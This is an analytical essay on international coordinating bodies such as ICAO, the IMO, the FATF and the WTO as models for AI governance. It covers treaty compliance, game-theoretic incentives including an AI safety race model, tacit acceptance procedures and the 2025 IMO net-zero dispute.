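# International policy-coordinating bodies as models for AI governance, and why states would comply

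## Bodies that coordinate national rules, and why they are proposed for AI

A policy-coordinating body is an international organisation that aligns the rules of different states without governing an industry itself. It sets standards, checks whether states apply them and helps those that struggle to do so, but leaves most enforcement to states. Such bodies exist for trade, aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Since 2018, researchers and governments have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI).

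Aviation is the clearest example of this arrangement. When a British-registered airliner lands in New York, the United States accepts Britain's certificate that the aircraft is fit to fly instead of certifying it itself, because both countries belong to the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). Article 33 requires each party to recognise the others' airworthiness certificates, provided the requirements behind them meet or exceed the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, writes those standards.

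The rule was tested in 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago on 25 May and all 271 people on board died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American DC-10s and, on 6 June, barred foreign ones from US airspace. European regulators drew up their own inspection programme, and Britain restored its DC-10 certificates on 19 June, but the FAA kept the ban until 13 July. Foreign airlines sued and won. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that one country may question another's airworthiness judgment only on the ground that the other country fails to observe the minimum standards, which the FAA had never alleged.

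An aircraft is trusted because its state's regulator is trusted. A jurisdictional certification is a finding that a state's laws and regulators, rather than a particular company or product, meet an international standard. ICAO audits states but does not quite certify them, since it leaves others to decide how to act on the results.

### Four jobs, and four bodies that do them

Mexico faced those consequences in May 2021, when the FAA found that it did not comply with ICAO standards and lowered its rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones or sell seats under an American partner's flight code. The FAA also gave Mexico's regulator technical help, and it restored the rating in September 2023. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe the case in their chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on older institutions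 and their lessons for AI.

That episode involved all four jobs of policy coordination: writing standards, checking states, helping them, and penalizing non-compliance. ICAO wrote the standards, and the FAA, a national agency, did the other three jobs. Checking is a form of monitoring, which means gathering evidence on whether a state or company meets the standard. The penalty was a mild case of conditional market access, where a state admits goods, services or carriers only if they come from a state that meets the standard.

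The first job usually aims at harmonisation, which means making different states' rules the same, or close enough that meeting one state's rules meets the others'. ICAO can set rules without waiting for 193 states to sign. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect some months later unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Procedures like this are called tacit acceptance, in which a rule change binds every party to a treaty on a set date unless enough of them object. Under ICAO's version, a state that finds a standard impracticable can opt out by notifying ICAO that its own practice differs.

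The four bodies that recur in proposals for AI divide the jobs as follows.

ICAO writes standards. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it also audits the legislation and resources governments use to oversee aviation, but never airlines or airports. It helps states fix the problems its auditors find but cannot penalise anyone, so penalties are left to states, which control access to their own airports.

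The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopts shipping treaties, trains officials in developing countries and audits governments. The audits began as a voluntary scheme in 2006 and became compulsory in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. The port state, the state whose port a ship enters, can penalize failure by detaining a substandard ship until its owner repairs it, even if the flag state, where the ship is registered, has passed it as safe.

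The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and its members review one another in "mutual evaluations". It also supports regional bodies that extend the reviews and training to other countries. The FATF names states with serious deficiencies and coordinates action against them. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025), states on the FATF's "grey list" are under increased monitoring and have promised to fix specified weaknesses by an agreed date.

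Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate trade rules by consensus and undergo periodic reviews of their trade policies, and developing economies get training and longer deadlines, according to the WTO's *What we do*. Independent experts rule on disputes between members, which makes the WTO's version of the fourth job the most court-like. But its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since its last member's term expired in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

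All four bodies do some version of the first three jobs. None can impose serious consequences for non-compliance on its own. The WTO comes closest, but even there, governments have to bring the complaints.

### Other kinds of international body

Proposals for AI also borrow from quite different kinds of organisations. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, and the existing organisations that inspired them, into seven models.

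| Model | What it is for | Common examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishing what experts know about a problem | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bringing governments towards a shared position | OECD, G7, G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligning national policies and standards | WTO, ICAO, IMO, FATF |
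| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Preventing the production, spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Giving warning of shocks and containing them | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pooling effort on a common scientific problem | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
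| Distribution of benefits and access | Getting a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

A policy-coordinating body exists to tell governments what to do, at least in outline. The IPCC only assesses the science of climate change, and CERN builds machines and runs experiments. The IAEA comparison causes the most confusion because the IAEA also sets standards and checks compliance. But its best-known inspectors verify what happens to nuclear material at facilities, against treaties that forbid most states to build nuclear weapons, whereas ICAO auditors examine a government's rules and the resources behind them.

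These categories describe kinds of work more than kinds of organisation, and they overlap heavily. Maas and Villalobos place the IAEA under coordination as well as enforcement, and its bank of nuclear fuel under distribution of benefits. They also cite a critic, Stewart, who suggests that the better lesson for AI comes from IAEA advisory missions, which assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. ICAO does similar work. Microsoft took a similar view after a workshop with specialists on these institutions, saying that deciding which functions AI needs matters more than finding the best analogy. The taxonomy gives limited help with that decision because Maas and Villalobos catalogued the models without measuring how well each one works.

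### The case for a body on AI, and the case against

The basic argument for international rules is that the harm crosses borders. Someone in one country can misuse a model built in a second country to attack people in a third. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded that if people anywhere can reach an AI product, a state's own regulation may not protect even its own residents. Their examples included systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals and code-writing systems that attackers could turn into cyberweapons. The worry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, and Ho and colleagues noted that those at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

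Another argument for international coordination is that national rules diverge. A developer that sells in forty countries may face forty sets of requirements, and it may decline to enter a country whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, partly because of the cost of compliance and partly for fear that its technology will be misused or stolen. Common standards would lower compliance costs and spare small regulators from having to develop safety tests from scratch. The argument may well be right, but the firms that make it would save money if governments accepted it. Several of Ho's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Microsoft lists the compatibility of national regulations among its three goals for international governance.

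Another fear is a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules one after another to avoid losing business or advantage to laxer states. The evidence from Ho and colleagues is thinner here. They observe that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they expect the pressure to grow as the technology improves. This shows that states are tempted to lower their standards, but not that any state has yet done so because another did.

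What a body would need to do depends on which of these arguments one accepts. If the only problem is that national rules differ, Ho and colleagues think that standards and practical help are enough, presumably because a state that wants access to AI products gains by matching its neighbours' rules. If states have a reason to defect, the body would also need to monitor them. Monitoring can range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and states find it harder to agree to more intrusive forms.

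Some approaches to governing AI don't assume that a new body is needed. Many international lawyers hold that human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on state responsibility already cover AI, because they apply to conduct regardless of the technology. Others would adapt existing organisations, for instance by extending the AI work of ICAO, the IMO and the International Telecommunication Union, or by giving the G20 a coordinating committee on AI. A third group would regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, through export controls on chips or the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union rules shape what companies and governments do elsewhere.

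Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions but accept much of these views. They warn that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed. States, they note, now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing bodies, and US policy has shifted towards non-binding agreements. Microsoft makes the same point about ICAO, whose founders met as the Second World War was ending, when formal treaty commitments were more likely to succeed.

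The claim that existing law suffices seems the weakest of the alternatives. A general duty to prevent harm does not specify which tests a model must pass, and it makes nobody responsible for checking the regulator. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found that the technical bodies ISO and IEC had begun to set some standards for AI, but that there was little implementation support, oversight or certification. Adapting an existing organisation is harder to dismiss because it could also fill that gap, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether a new or existing body should do the work.

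Several such bodies have nonetheless been proposed since 2018. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation (IAIO) in 2018, and Kemp and colleagues proposed a Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law in 2019. In 2023, Rumman Chowdhury proposed a global governance body for generative AI, Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization, and Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a second International AI Organization, also abbreviated IAIO. Chowdhury and Trager both co-authored Ho's paper as well. A United Nations advisory body published its recommendations in 2024. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first session scheduled for July 2026.

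### State disinterest

These designs all share a weakness when they leave enforcement to governments. According to Ho and colleagues, the impact of such an organisation depends on states adopting its standards or agreeing to monitoring, and a state may have no reason to do either. This state disinterest takes three forms: the state is indifferent to the rule, unable to apply it, or better off without it.

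Many countries are likely to be indifferent about adopting AI rules of their own. A country with no frontier developers may want other countries to regulate theirs but see little point in paying for a licensing office when it has no developers to license.

Shipping officials are most familiar with non-compliance by states that are unable to comply. According to IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination*, some governments that accept its treaties lack the expertise, experience and resources to enforce them, and casualty and detention rates differ markedly between flags with a well-staffed maritime administration and those without one. Training can help such states, but the figures cannot show how many of the poor performers are unable to do better and how many have chosen not to spend the money.

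International bodies have the most difficulty with states that are better off without a rule, as ICAO's record shows. Heffernan and Schwartz credit the organisation with its greatest successes in safety, where every member has a stake in aircraft not crashing. It has struggled with carbon emissions, despite having the same members and much the same procedures. China and Russia declined to join the voluntary first phase of its offsetting scheme, which runs through 2026, arguing that the timetable would penalise developing countries. Both said they would take part once participation becomes mandatory in 2027. Something similar may hold for AI. Maas and Villalobos cite work by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones.

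Training does not help with a state in this last position, which needs a reward for complying or a penalty for not complying. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation, or restricting AI imports from states without certification. Willing states could also start on their own by forming a club, a limited group that sets rules for itself and gives its members benefits that outsiders lack. Clubs decide faster, but Ho and colleagues caution that other countries may then be harder to enlist, and those left outside could include the states whose laxity prompted the rules.

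## Why states adopt common rules, and why they decline

Whether a state needs a reward or a penalty before it adopts a rule depends on what it could gain by ignoring the rule while everyone else obeyed. In a coordination problem it would gain nothing, because each state wants to follow the rule once others do. For example, if two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same radio frequency, neither can be heard, so once one has settled on a frequency, the other hurts itself by using it too. Expensive safety rules pose a cooperation problem, in which each state gains by letting others bear the cost. A country that skips the rules saves money and still enjoys the safety its neighbours pay for.

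### Coordination and cooperation

The political scientist Arthur Stein drew this distinction with simple game theory in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). In a coordination problem, he argues, the parties would accept any of several outcomes and all want to avoid another, so a rule only has to pick one of the acceptable outcomes. One of his examples is ICAO's language rule, under which air traffic control centres keep enough English speakers on duty to talk to any foreign pilot who does not know the local language. An airline whose pilots spoke neither English nor the local language would gain nothing and might lose an aircraft. Stein calls such rules self-enforcing because anyone who breaks them suffers at once, without anyone else having to impose a penalty.

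A cooperation problem resembles the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Tariffs are the usual example. All countries are richer when goods cross borders freely, but any one of them can improve its position by taxing imports, as long as the others don't respond. In the 1930s they did respond, and trade collapsed. An agreement to prevent this has to define cheating and make it visible enough that members can reasonably expect to catch it, which is why arms control treaties describe verification in such detail.

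In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticized scholars for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, when coordination games have very different properties. But coordination can be difficult too. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner studied broadcasting, telecommunications and satellite sensing, and found that governments mostly disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to choose. Their interests and relative power explained the outcomes.

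Stein illustrates the same difficulty with two drivers who reach a crossroads together. Both want to avoid a crash, but neither wants to wait. A rule that favours the car on the right treats drivers about equally over time, whereas a rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens always favours the same people. The system for allocating radio frequencies was closer to the Cadillac rule. Countries claimed unused frequencies and registered them, and as the band filled up, developing countries demanded a planned allocation instead. Some of them, Stein writes, had come to prefer a jammed signal to no signal at all, so the old rule no longer enforced itself.

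Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that on most issues, states first have to bargain over the terms of a rule and then enforce it. States that expect to live under a rule for decades have more to lose by breaking it, which helps enforcement, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms before agreeing to it.

### Which AI rules are which

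Much of the technical groundwork for AI regulation is a coordination problem. Many proposals would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or "compute", measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training run or also the computation later used to refine and run the model. Either answer would work if all regulators used the same one. The same is true of the format of incident reports, the layout of test results and the numbering of AI chips.

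Governments that agree on how to count FLOP may still disagree about where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold burdens states with many developers and leaves most others unaffected. Test methods can cause similar disputes, because a state whose companies already use one method saves money if everyone else has to switch to it.

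The most burdensome rules pose cooperation problems. They include testing a model before release, with a regulator able to stop the release, securing models against theft, and limiting the most dangerous kinds of development. A state that adopts such rules slows its own developers, while much of the protection goes to people in other countries. Ho and colleagues write that the geopolitical benefits of AI may also make states reluctant to regulate it adequately. They consider monitoring and controls on inputs such as chips as responses to problems of this kind.

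A single AI rule often combines parts that states readily accept with parts they have reason to evade. For example, states can easily agree on a format for chip serial numbers, but a chip register only works if they also declare the chips they would prefer to hide.

### Ten states and a costly rule

Suppose ten identical states are considering a safety rule. Adopting it uses 4 units of a state's resources and gives every state, including the adopter, a benefit worth 1 unit. If all ten adopt, each has a net gain of 6 units (10 minus 4). But a state gets back only 1 of the 4 units from its own adoption, so it is better off by 3 if it abstains, however many others adopt. Acting alone, no state adopts, and each has a net gain of 0.

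If each adopter shuts non-adopters out of its market, an outsider loses 0.8 per adopter. The example assumes for now that adopters lose nothing by doing this. With three adopters, an outsider loses 2.4, which is less than the 3 it saves by abstaining. With four, it would lose 3.2, so a state joins once four others have. Five founders are therefore enough to bring in the rest. Each founder faces four other adopters and has no reason to leave, and the remaining states face five, so they have even more reason to join.

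| Other states that have adopted | Adopt | Abstain, no exclusion | Abstain, excluded | Large state abstains, excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The last column shows a state with a huge home market, which loses only 0.2 per adopter. With nine adopters it loses at most 1.8, less than the 3 it saves by staying out, so it never joins. Its net gain is then 7.2, compared with 5 for each of the nine that adopt.

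An indifferent state, which bears the cost of 4 but gets no benefit from anyone's adoption, is easier to bring in. It joins once six others have, only two more than an ordinary state requires, but it ends up 4 worse off than it would be without the rule. The other nine states gain 9 between them from its adoption, so they could cover its costs for less than 0.45 each and still benefit. Neither exclusion nor payment works by itself for a state that lacks the officials to apply the rule, which also needs practical help.

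The most important omission is the trade that states lose by excluding non-adopters. If both sides lose 0.8 from every closed border, founders bear heavy losses while the group is small, and a state joins only once seven others have, so eight founders are needed instead of five. The large state makes this worse, since an adopter presumably loses more by giving up a huge market than a small one. Each adopter would do best to keep trading with the large state while the others excluded it.

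*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes, as one option, making the exclusion of uncertified jurisdictions a condition of certification. A state tempted to keep trading with them could then lose its own certificate. States normally have to act together to start enforcing a rule, but here they would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. This seems likely to work when the outsider is small, but members may find it quite easy to agree to exempt one of the world's largest markets.

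The example also assumes that each additional adopter brings the same benefit. Suppose instead that one careless state can release a model that harms everyone, so the benefit of 10 arrives only if all ten states adopt. A state that adopts then gains 6 if the other nine also adopt, and loses 4 if any of them doesn't. This is closer to a coordination problem, in which even the large state would want to join if it trusted the rest to do so. AI risks probably lie somewhere between these two cases, since each careful state removes some of the danger but not all of it.

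### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett has studied a general version of this problem, mostly for environmental treaties. In this literature, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This sense is looser than Stein's, because the loss from leaving may come from how the remaining members respond. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as an implicit carrot and stick, in which members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

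Without a further penalty, such treaties tend to be small. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give an example in which a state keeps 5 if it does not contribute to a common good, and each contribution gives every state 2. Two members acting together would not contribute, since each would give up 5 to get 4. Three would, because each would get 6. If one of the three left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would drop from 6 to 5, so it stays. A fourth state would get 8 by joining but 11 by staying out. The treaty therefore has three members whether there are ten states or two hundred. If all ten states in a ten-state world contributed, each would get 20.

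Trade restrictions can support treaties with more members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and bans trade in them between parties and non-parties. It took effect only after a minimum number of states had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner's finding that, because of the trade ban, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt. The MARPOL convention against oil pollution from ships used a technical standard for tankers to similar effect. Coastal states had reason to keep substandard tankers out of their ports, and each state that did so made a compliant tanker more useful to its owner.

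Barrett and Dannenberg also challenge economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would put tariffs on goods from non-members. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find this promise credible, because a country refrains from raising tariffs only if it expects others to do the same. In their model, retaliation can either leave countries with no reason to join or create two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. When there are two stable outcomes, a state that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining finds it safer to stay out.

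They tested this on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. In each phase after the first, the players voted on whether to tie cooperation on trade to contributions to a common good. In the unilateral version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the multilateral version, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute. Each main version had 20 groups. When the gains from trade were high, 19 groups tried the link under each version. Of these, 15 coordinated successfully under the unilateral version, and almost all did under the multilateral version. When the gains were low, every unilateral group tried the link but fewer than half succeeded, while three quarters of the multilateral groups tried it and succeeded.

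A treaty should therefore set a minimum number of members, so that nobody bears the costs of exclusion until the group is large enough to draw in the rest. I would not put much weight on the exact success rates, because the players were identical, knew the payoffs and could see what everyone had done, and no group contained a member that exclusion would barely affect. Later evidence on how real governments respond to penalties is a better guide to their size.

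*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* lists three incentives, taken from Hovi and colleagues, that a climate treaty must provide: to sign up to deep commitments, to remain a member, and to comply. Barrett considers participation harder to secure than compliance, and thinks a treaty that can secure participation can usually secure compliance too. Other scholars have argued for decades about why states fail to comply.

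### Why states break rules they have accepted

One school regards most violations as problems to manage. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties because they have calculated that doing so serves their interests. More often the treaty is unclear, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change in ways the government cannot control. The remedies are to settle disputes about meaning, provide money and expertise, and make each state's conduct visible to the others. Sanctions have little place in this view because they are costly, only major powers can impose them alone, and they may damage cooperation on other matters.

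Chayes and Chayes adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties. They find it more useful than the opposite assumption, but say that no empirical procedure could verify the general level of compliance. They judge a treaty by whether compliance is acceptable given the interests it protects, not by whether compliance is strict.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states that expect trouble enforcing a demanding treaty can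 sign an easy one and comply with it almost perfectly.

Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how much a treaty changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model of a tariff agreement, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cuts grow, so deeper cuts require longer punishment to deter cheating. If tariffs start at 100 percent and each side punishes violations by raising them again, a 5 percent cut requires two periods of punishment, and even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, but the relationship between depth and punishment requires little more than a temptation to cheat.

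Their cases fit this account fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had already planned. When governments deepened their trade commitments by creating the WTO, they also made retaliation easier to authorise. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required a lot of its parties, and they cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. Vague wording or a shortage of administrators is unlikely to explain these violations.

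Arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because these treaties made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what its government wanted, so the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked. They may well be right, but their argument depends heavily on guessing what states would have done without a treaty, and they admit that their measure of depth is crude.

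Downs and colleagues use the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow agreement. They cite earlier work by Barrett and a study by Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that the treaty formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Barrett later treated the treaty as a success for trade restrictions. Both views could be right if the treaty required little of the countries that led it and more of those that joined because of the trade ban.

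I find Downs and colleagues more convincing about rules that require sacrifice, and Chayes and Chayes more convincing about the many states that have no particular wish to cheat. IMO's experience with understaffed maritime administrations mostly fits the second account. For AI, Downs and colleagues' warning about depth is more urgent. Scholefield and colleagues note that many international AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. If states and companies honour these, that will be little evidence that they would honour a rule that made them delay a valuable model.

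### When rivalry makes states cut safety

States have the strongest motive to compete over the most valuable AI models. Trager and colleagues warn that competition can push firms and states to take greater risks, and Scholefield and colleagues expect it to lead to neglect of safety unless states collaborate. Formal models help to show when competition would have these effects.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model in which several teams, which could be states, race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so a less capable team can overtake a better one by taking more risk. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory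 at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The laggard must then choose a safety level 0.2 below the leader's to catch up. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity, because above that the laggard would rather gamble on overtaking. The result is a 60 percent chance of disaster. With enmity of 1 the chance rises to 80 percent, and with enmity of 0.2 or less neither state cuts safety at all. Racing is therefore dangerous when the lead is small compared with the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so transparency does not always calm a race.

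Suppose both states sign a treaty promising full safety, and the leader is again ahead by 0.2 with enmity of 0.5. The laggard gets 0.5 if it keeps its promise and almost 0.8 if it secretly cuts safety just enough to win. To deter cheating, a penalty would have to reduce the laggard's payoff by about 0.3, nearly a third of the value of winning the race. Exclusion from a few markets might get a state to license its developers but fall far short of that penalty.

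All this rests on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that the winner takes all of it, and that greater safety always means slower development. If customers prefer reliable systems, or if being second is nearly as good as being first, the pressure to cut safety is weaker. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state would catch its rival cheating in time to respond.

An enmity of 1 is an extreme case, but it matches Stein's warning that states concerned only with their position relative to others have no common interests, and so no reason to make an agreement. Few governments are likely to be so indifferent to a disaster that would also hit their own people. The worse they believe a disaster would be, the less the difference between winning and losing matters by comparison, and the less they will risk to win. Stein gives a precedent for knowledge changing states'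 interests in this way. In the mid-nineteenth century, states used quarantine rules against their commercial rivals. Once scientists had worked out how cholera, yellow fever and plague spread, governments had a basis for agreeing on common rules.

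## Writing common rules and keeping them current

Governments that agree on the need for a rule still have to write it, bring it into force and revise it as the technology changes. ICAO and the IMO have done this for decades without needing every member's approval. Both can act fairly quickly when most states support a rule or are indifferent to it. A recent dispute over shipping emissions suggests that their procedures help far less when a major power objects.

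### How ICAO makes a standard

A new aviation standard begins with a proposal from a state, ICAO itself or an outside organisation such as IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. ICAO usually gives the technical work to a panel of experts. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* describes the panels as groups of specialists from states and international organisations who must produce rules that are practical for the people who will use them.

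The panel's draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which manages ICAO's technical work. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* they act independently of those states. The commission first reviews the draft, and ICAO then sends it to states and international organisations for comment. The commission considers the replies in a final review and recommends the text to the Council, whose 36 member states adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

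ICAO says proposals usually take about two years to be adopted, though urgent ones can move faster and others take longer. Members then have at least three months to register disapproval. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices and constantly revises many of them.

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 aviation treaty, lets states opt out of a standard they cannot or do not want to meet. A state must notify ICAO of any difference between its own practice and the standard immediately, or within 60 days of adoption when ICAO amends an existing standard. The ICAO Council must then tell every other state.

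This right to differ makes the two-thirds vote tolerable. A country with two small airports can declare a difference from a standard written for busy ones instead of fighting its adoption. ICAO can therefore set standards that suit most states, even if the weakest cannot meet them.

But declaring a difference can restrict where a state's aircraft may fly. If a state tells ICAO that it will certify airliners with weaker fire protection than the standard requires, other states may refuse its certificates, because it has admitted the kind of shortfall that the FAA failed to allege in the DC-10 case. Under Articles 39 and 40, the certificate must also list the shortfall, and the aircraft may fly abroad only with permission from each state it enters.

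States that have fallen behind have an obvious reason not to declare it. ICAO's audits address this problem, among others. The penalty also matters little to a state whose aircraft never fly abroad.

A similar right would suit AI rules that mainly benefit the states that follow them, such as a common format for incident reports. It would be much less suitable for a rule against releasing dangerous models, because such a model could harm people in other countries, and a notice filed by its home state would do little to protect them.

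### How the IMO came to treat silence as consent

The IMO's early treaties required governments to accept each amendment explicitly, and an amendment usually took effect only once two thirds of the parties had accepted it. As more states joined a treaty, amending it could require more acceptances than bringing it into force had. For example, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974, governments wrote a new convention that incorporated all six.

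The new convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten the period to as little as one year. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

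One recent amendment requires the master of a ship that loses containers overboard to report the loss, because the containers can endanger other ships. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it on 23 May 2024, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2024). An IMO resolution on life-saving equipment, which had the same timetable, set 1 July 2025 as the date when its amendments would be deemed accepted unless enough governments had objected by then. The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2026, just over nineteen months after its adoption.

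Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing doesn't hold up an amendment. IMO counts 108 parties to Annex VI of MARPOL, the part of the ship pollution treaty that covers air pollution. If amendments needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, 72 governments would have to act to bring one into effect. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless at least 36 parties object, or a smaller number whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

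Tacit acceptance is therefore a good remedy for one form of state disinterest, the failure to respond to a proposed rule. Under explicit acceptance, a government that stays silent because it is indifferent or its transport ministry is overworked has the same effect as an opponent. Tacit acceptance counts that silence as consent, so the government helps the rule take effect as a supporter would. The procedure does not make that government apply the rule afterwards or reduce the number of real opponents.

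### The net-zero dispute

The IMO met real opposition when it tried to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 its Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases that a large ship emits per unit of energy, counting emissions from both producing and using the fuel, and the limits would tighten each year. A ship that exceeded them would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into an international fund, which would reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

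The committee planned to adopt the framework in October 2025, so that tacit acceptance could bring it into force late in 2027. The United States had already withdrawn from the April meeting and urged other governments to reconsider. Shortly before the October session, it listed measures it might take against supporters, including visa restrictions, sanctions and port fees, according to a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). The United States, which has a huge market, was threatening to penalise states for adopting a rule, whereas conditional market access usually penalises states for refusing one.

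The United States could have formally objected, since a MARPOL amendment does not bind parties that reject it. But this would probably have achieved little, because the framework covers large ocean-going ships whatever their flag, and port states may inspect foreign ships for compliance. Much of America's trade would still have travelled on ships that had to pay. The right to object, like ICAO's right to differ, is enough for a state that only wants to be exempt from a rule, but not for one that wants no such rule at all.

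At the October session, the United States, Saudi Arabia and other opponents proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, as Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, explains that the draft contained fixed dates that started soon after the tacit acceptance period. Explicit acceptance would have left the draft's entry into force uncertain, and some requirements might have applied retroactively by the time enough governments had ratified it.

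The committee never voted on the framework because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. Adopting the framework would have required two thirds of the Annex VI parties voting, but a simple majority was enough to postpone the decision for a year. The 57 included many states that had not declared a position, as well as opponents of the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

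Even after a successful vote, states with half of the world's tonnage could have blocked the measure by objecting. The opponents included Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries. The tonnage rule gives countries with large registries influence out of proportion to their size. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it needed their help to use the rule.

The talks resumed in 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke on the framework at the spring session, which sent it to working groups. According to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the states that spoke in November still favoured the framework's main design, but the working group could not agree on a text. By then, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's Annex VI did not allow mandatory payments, although the IMO's legal division had earlier advised that the parties could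 decide to include them.

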